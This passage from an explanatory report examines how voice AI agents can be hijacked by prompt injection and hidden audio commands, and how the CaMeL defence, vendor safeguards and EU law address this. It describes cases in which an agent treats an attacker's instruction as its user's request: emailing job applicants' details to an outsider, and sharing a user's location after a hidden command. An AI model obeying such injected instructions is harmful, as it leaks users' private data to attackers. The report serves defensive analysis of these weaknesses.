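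*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in text-based systems where several agents work together. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL and in 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The paper also introduced a version that keeps instructions separate from data when one agent passes work to another, and no attack succeeded against it. This version completed fewer ordinary tasks, but the loss was modest for the most capable models.

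One of their attacks shows why protecting each agent separately was not enough. A user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a malicious instruction. One agent read the database, and a second passed the summary to a third, which sent messages. The third agent treated everything it received as its user's request, including the malicious instruction, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

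None of these researchers tested CaMeL with hidden sounds, so its value to a voice agent can only be inferred. If a user types a request to summarise a tampered meeting recording and email the summary to Anna, the privileged model writes a program with just those two steps. Only the quarantined model receives the recording. Even if an AudioHijack recording took complete control of the quarantined model, that model could not look up the calendar or write to the attacker, because the program contains no such step.

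The attacker could still falsify the summary or insert a malicious link, and Anna would receive it from someone she trusts. The protection would also weaken if the user then told the agent to carry out whatever the meeting had decided, because the agent would have to read the untrusted summary to plan those actions. If one audio language model received both the user's spoken request and the recording, there would be no separation between them.

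Suppose a user asks about the weather while an attacker plays a hidden command to share the user's location. If speech recognition puts both into the transcript, the privileged model receives them as one request and writes a program that looks up the weather and shares the location. CaMeL runs the program because it treats the whole request as trusted, including the part the attacker added.

The published descriptions support this inference, although they do not mention false audio commands. Nikolaou and colleagues state that CaMeL's threat model assumes the user's prompt is trustworthy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that fixing the plan in advance does not stop malicious instructions in that prompt, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list the same assumption as a weakness. The attack on the job applicants' data is a close parallel, since an outsider's words became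 dangerous when an agent mistook them for its user's.

CaMeL's labels probably would not help either. In the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, values written directly into the program count as trusted, and values from the user's request have their own label, separate from untrusted data. If a false command included the attacker's phone number, the number would presumably be labeled as trusted or as the user's, so a rule against sending anything to an untrusted recipient would not block it.

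Rules that apply to everyone would be more useful here. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole program before any tool runs, and can require one step to come before another. In their example, a security team must approve isolating a computer from the network. A voice agent could similarly refuse any program that makes a payment without an on-screen confirmation, no matter who seems to have requested the payment. The check may block some safe programs because it must consider every path a program might take.

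### What Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI offer

The four companies differ mainly in who has to make the decision about protection. The table lists safeguards for some sensitive actions.

| Company | Action | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Shopping through Alexa | The owner can turn it off, limit it to recognised voices or require a four-digit code |
| Amazon | Using other companies' Alexa skills | The developer can add PIN confirmation |
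| Apple | Using Siri on a locked iPhone | The owner can turn it off |
| Google | Hearing personal content from a locked phone | Gemini asks the user to unlock the phone |
| Google | Calling or texting from a locked phone | Gemini does this only if the owner has allowed it |
| Google | Unlocking a door | Gemini refuses and directs the user to the Google Home app |
| OpenAI | Running a tool in a developer's own voice agent | The developer can require approval |

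Google's restrictions on doors and personal content apply without any action by the owner, while Amazon leaves more to the owner's choice. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes a code that owners can switch on, similar to the one the company recommended after the dollhouse incident. According to Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills*, developers can make the PIN optional, and users then have to find the setting in the Alexa app. Many people never change such settings, so the default probably matters more than the number of options.

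OpenAI supplies voice models to developers, who decide what their agents can do. Its software kit can pause a tool call until someone approves it, but the developer has to mark the tool as needing approval and design the approval request. A bank and a hobbyist could therefore use the same voice model with very different levels of protection.

Google also tells users that home controls in Gemini are "for convenience only" and warns against relying on them where a failure could cause injury. This is sensible advice for most households, but a disabled person who controls the heating or calls for help by voice may depend on these controls for safety as well as convenience.

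### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. They must resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and where appropriate their protections must cover inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, a description that closely fits adversarial audio. The article leaves the choice of safeguards to the company and does not require voice matching or a PIN.

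The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These would include a voice agent that sorts emergency calls by urgency, and possibly one that acts as a safety component in certain machinery, but not an ordinary shopping assistant. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original timetable, the article would apply to uses such as emergency calls from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

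Product-security law covers many more voice agents. Since 1 August 2025, rules under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive have required internet-connected wireless devices to protect networks and personal data. Devices that let people transfer money must also protect against fraud.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force on 10 December 2024, lists smart home virtual assistants and smart door locks as "important" products. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to supply secure default settings, protect against unauthorised access, limit the damage from incidents and fix vulnerabilities while they support the product. They might then find it harder to justify making purchase codes optional, though the Act does not mention such codes.

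Part of the Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to send more details within 72 hours. A campaign of false commands against real households should trigger this duty if the manufacturer learns of it and traces it to a weakness in the product, but a researcher's demonstration on their own phone would not.
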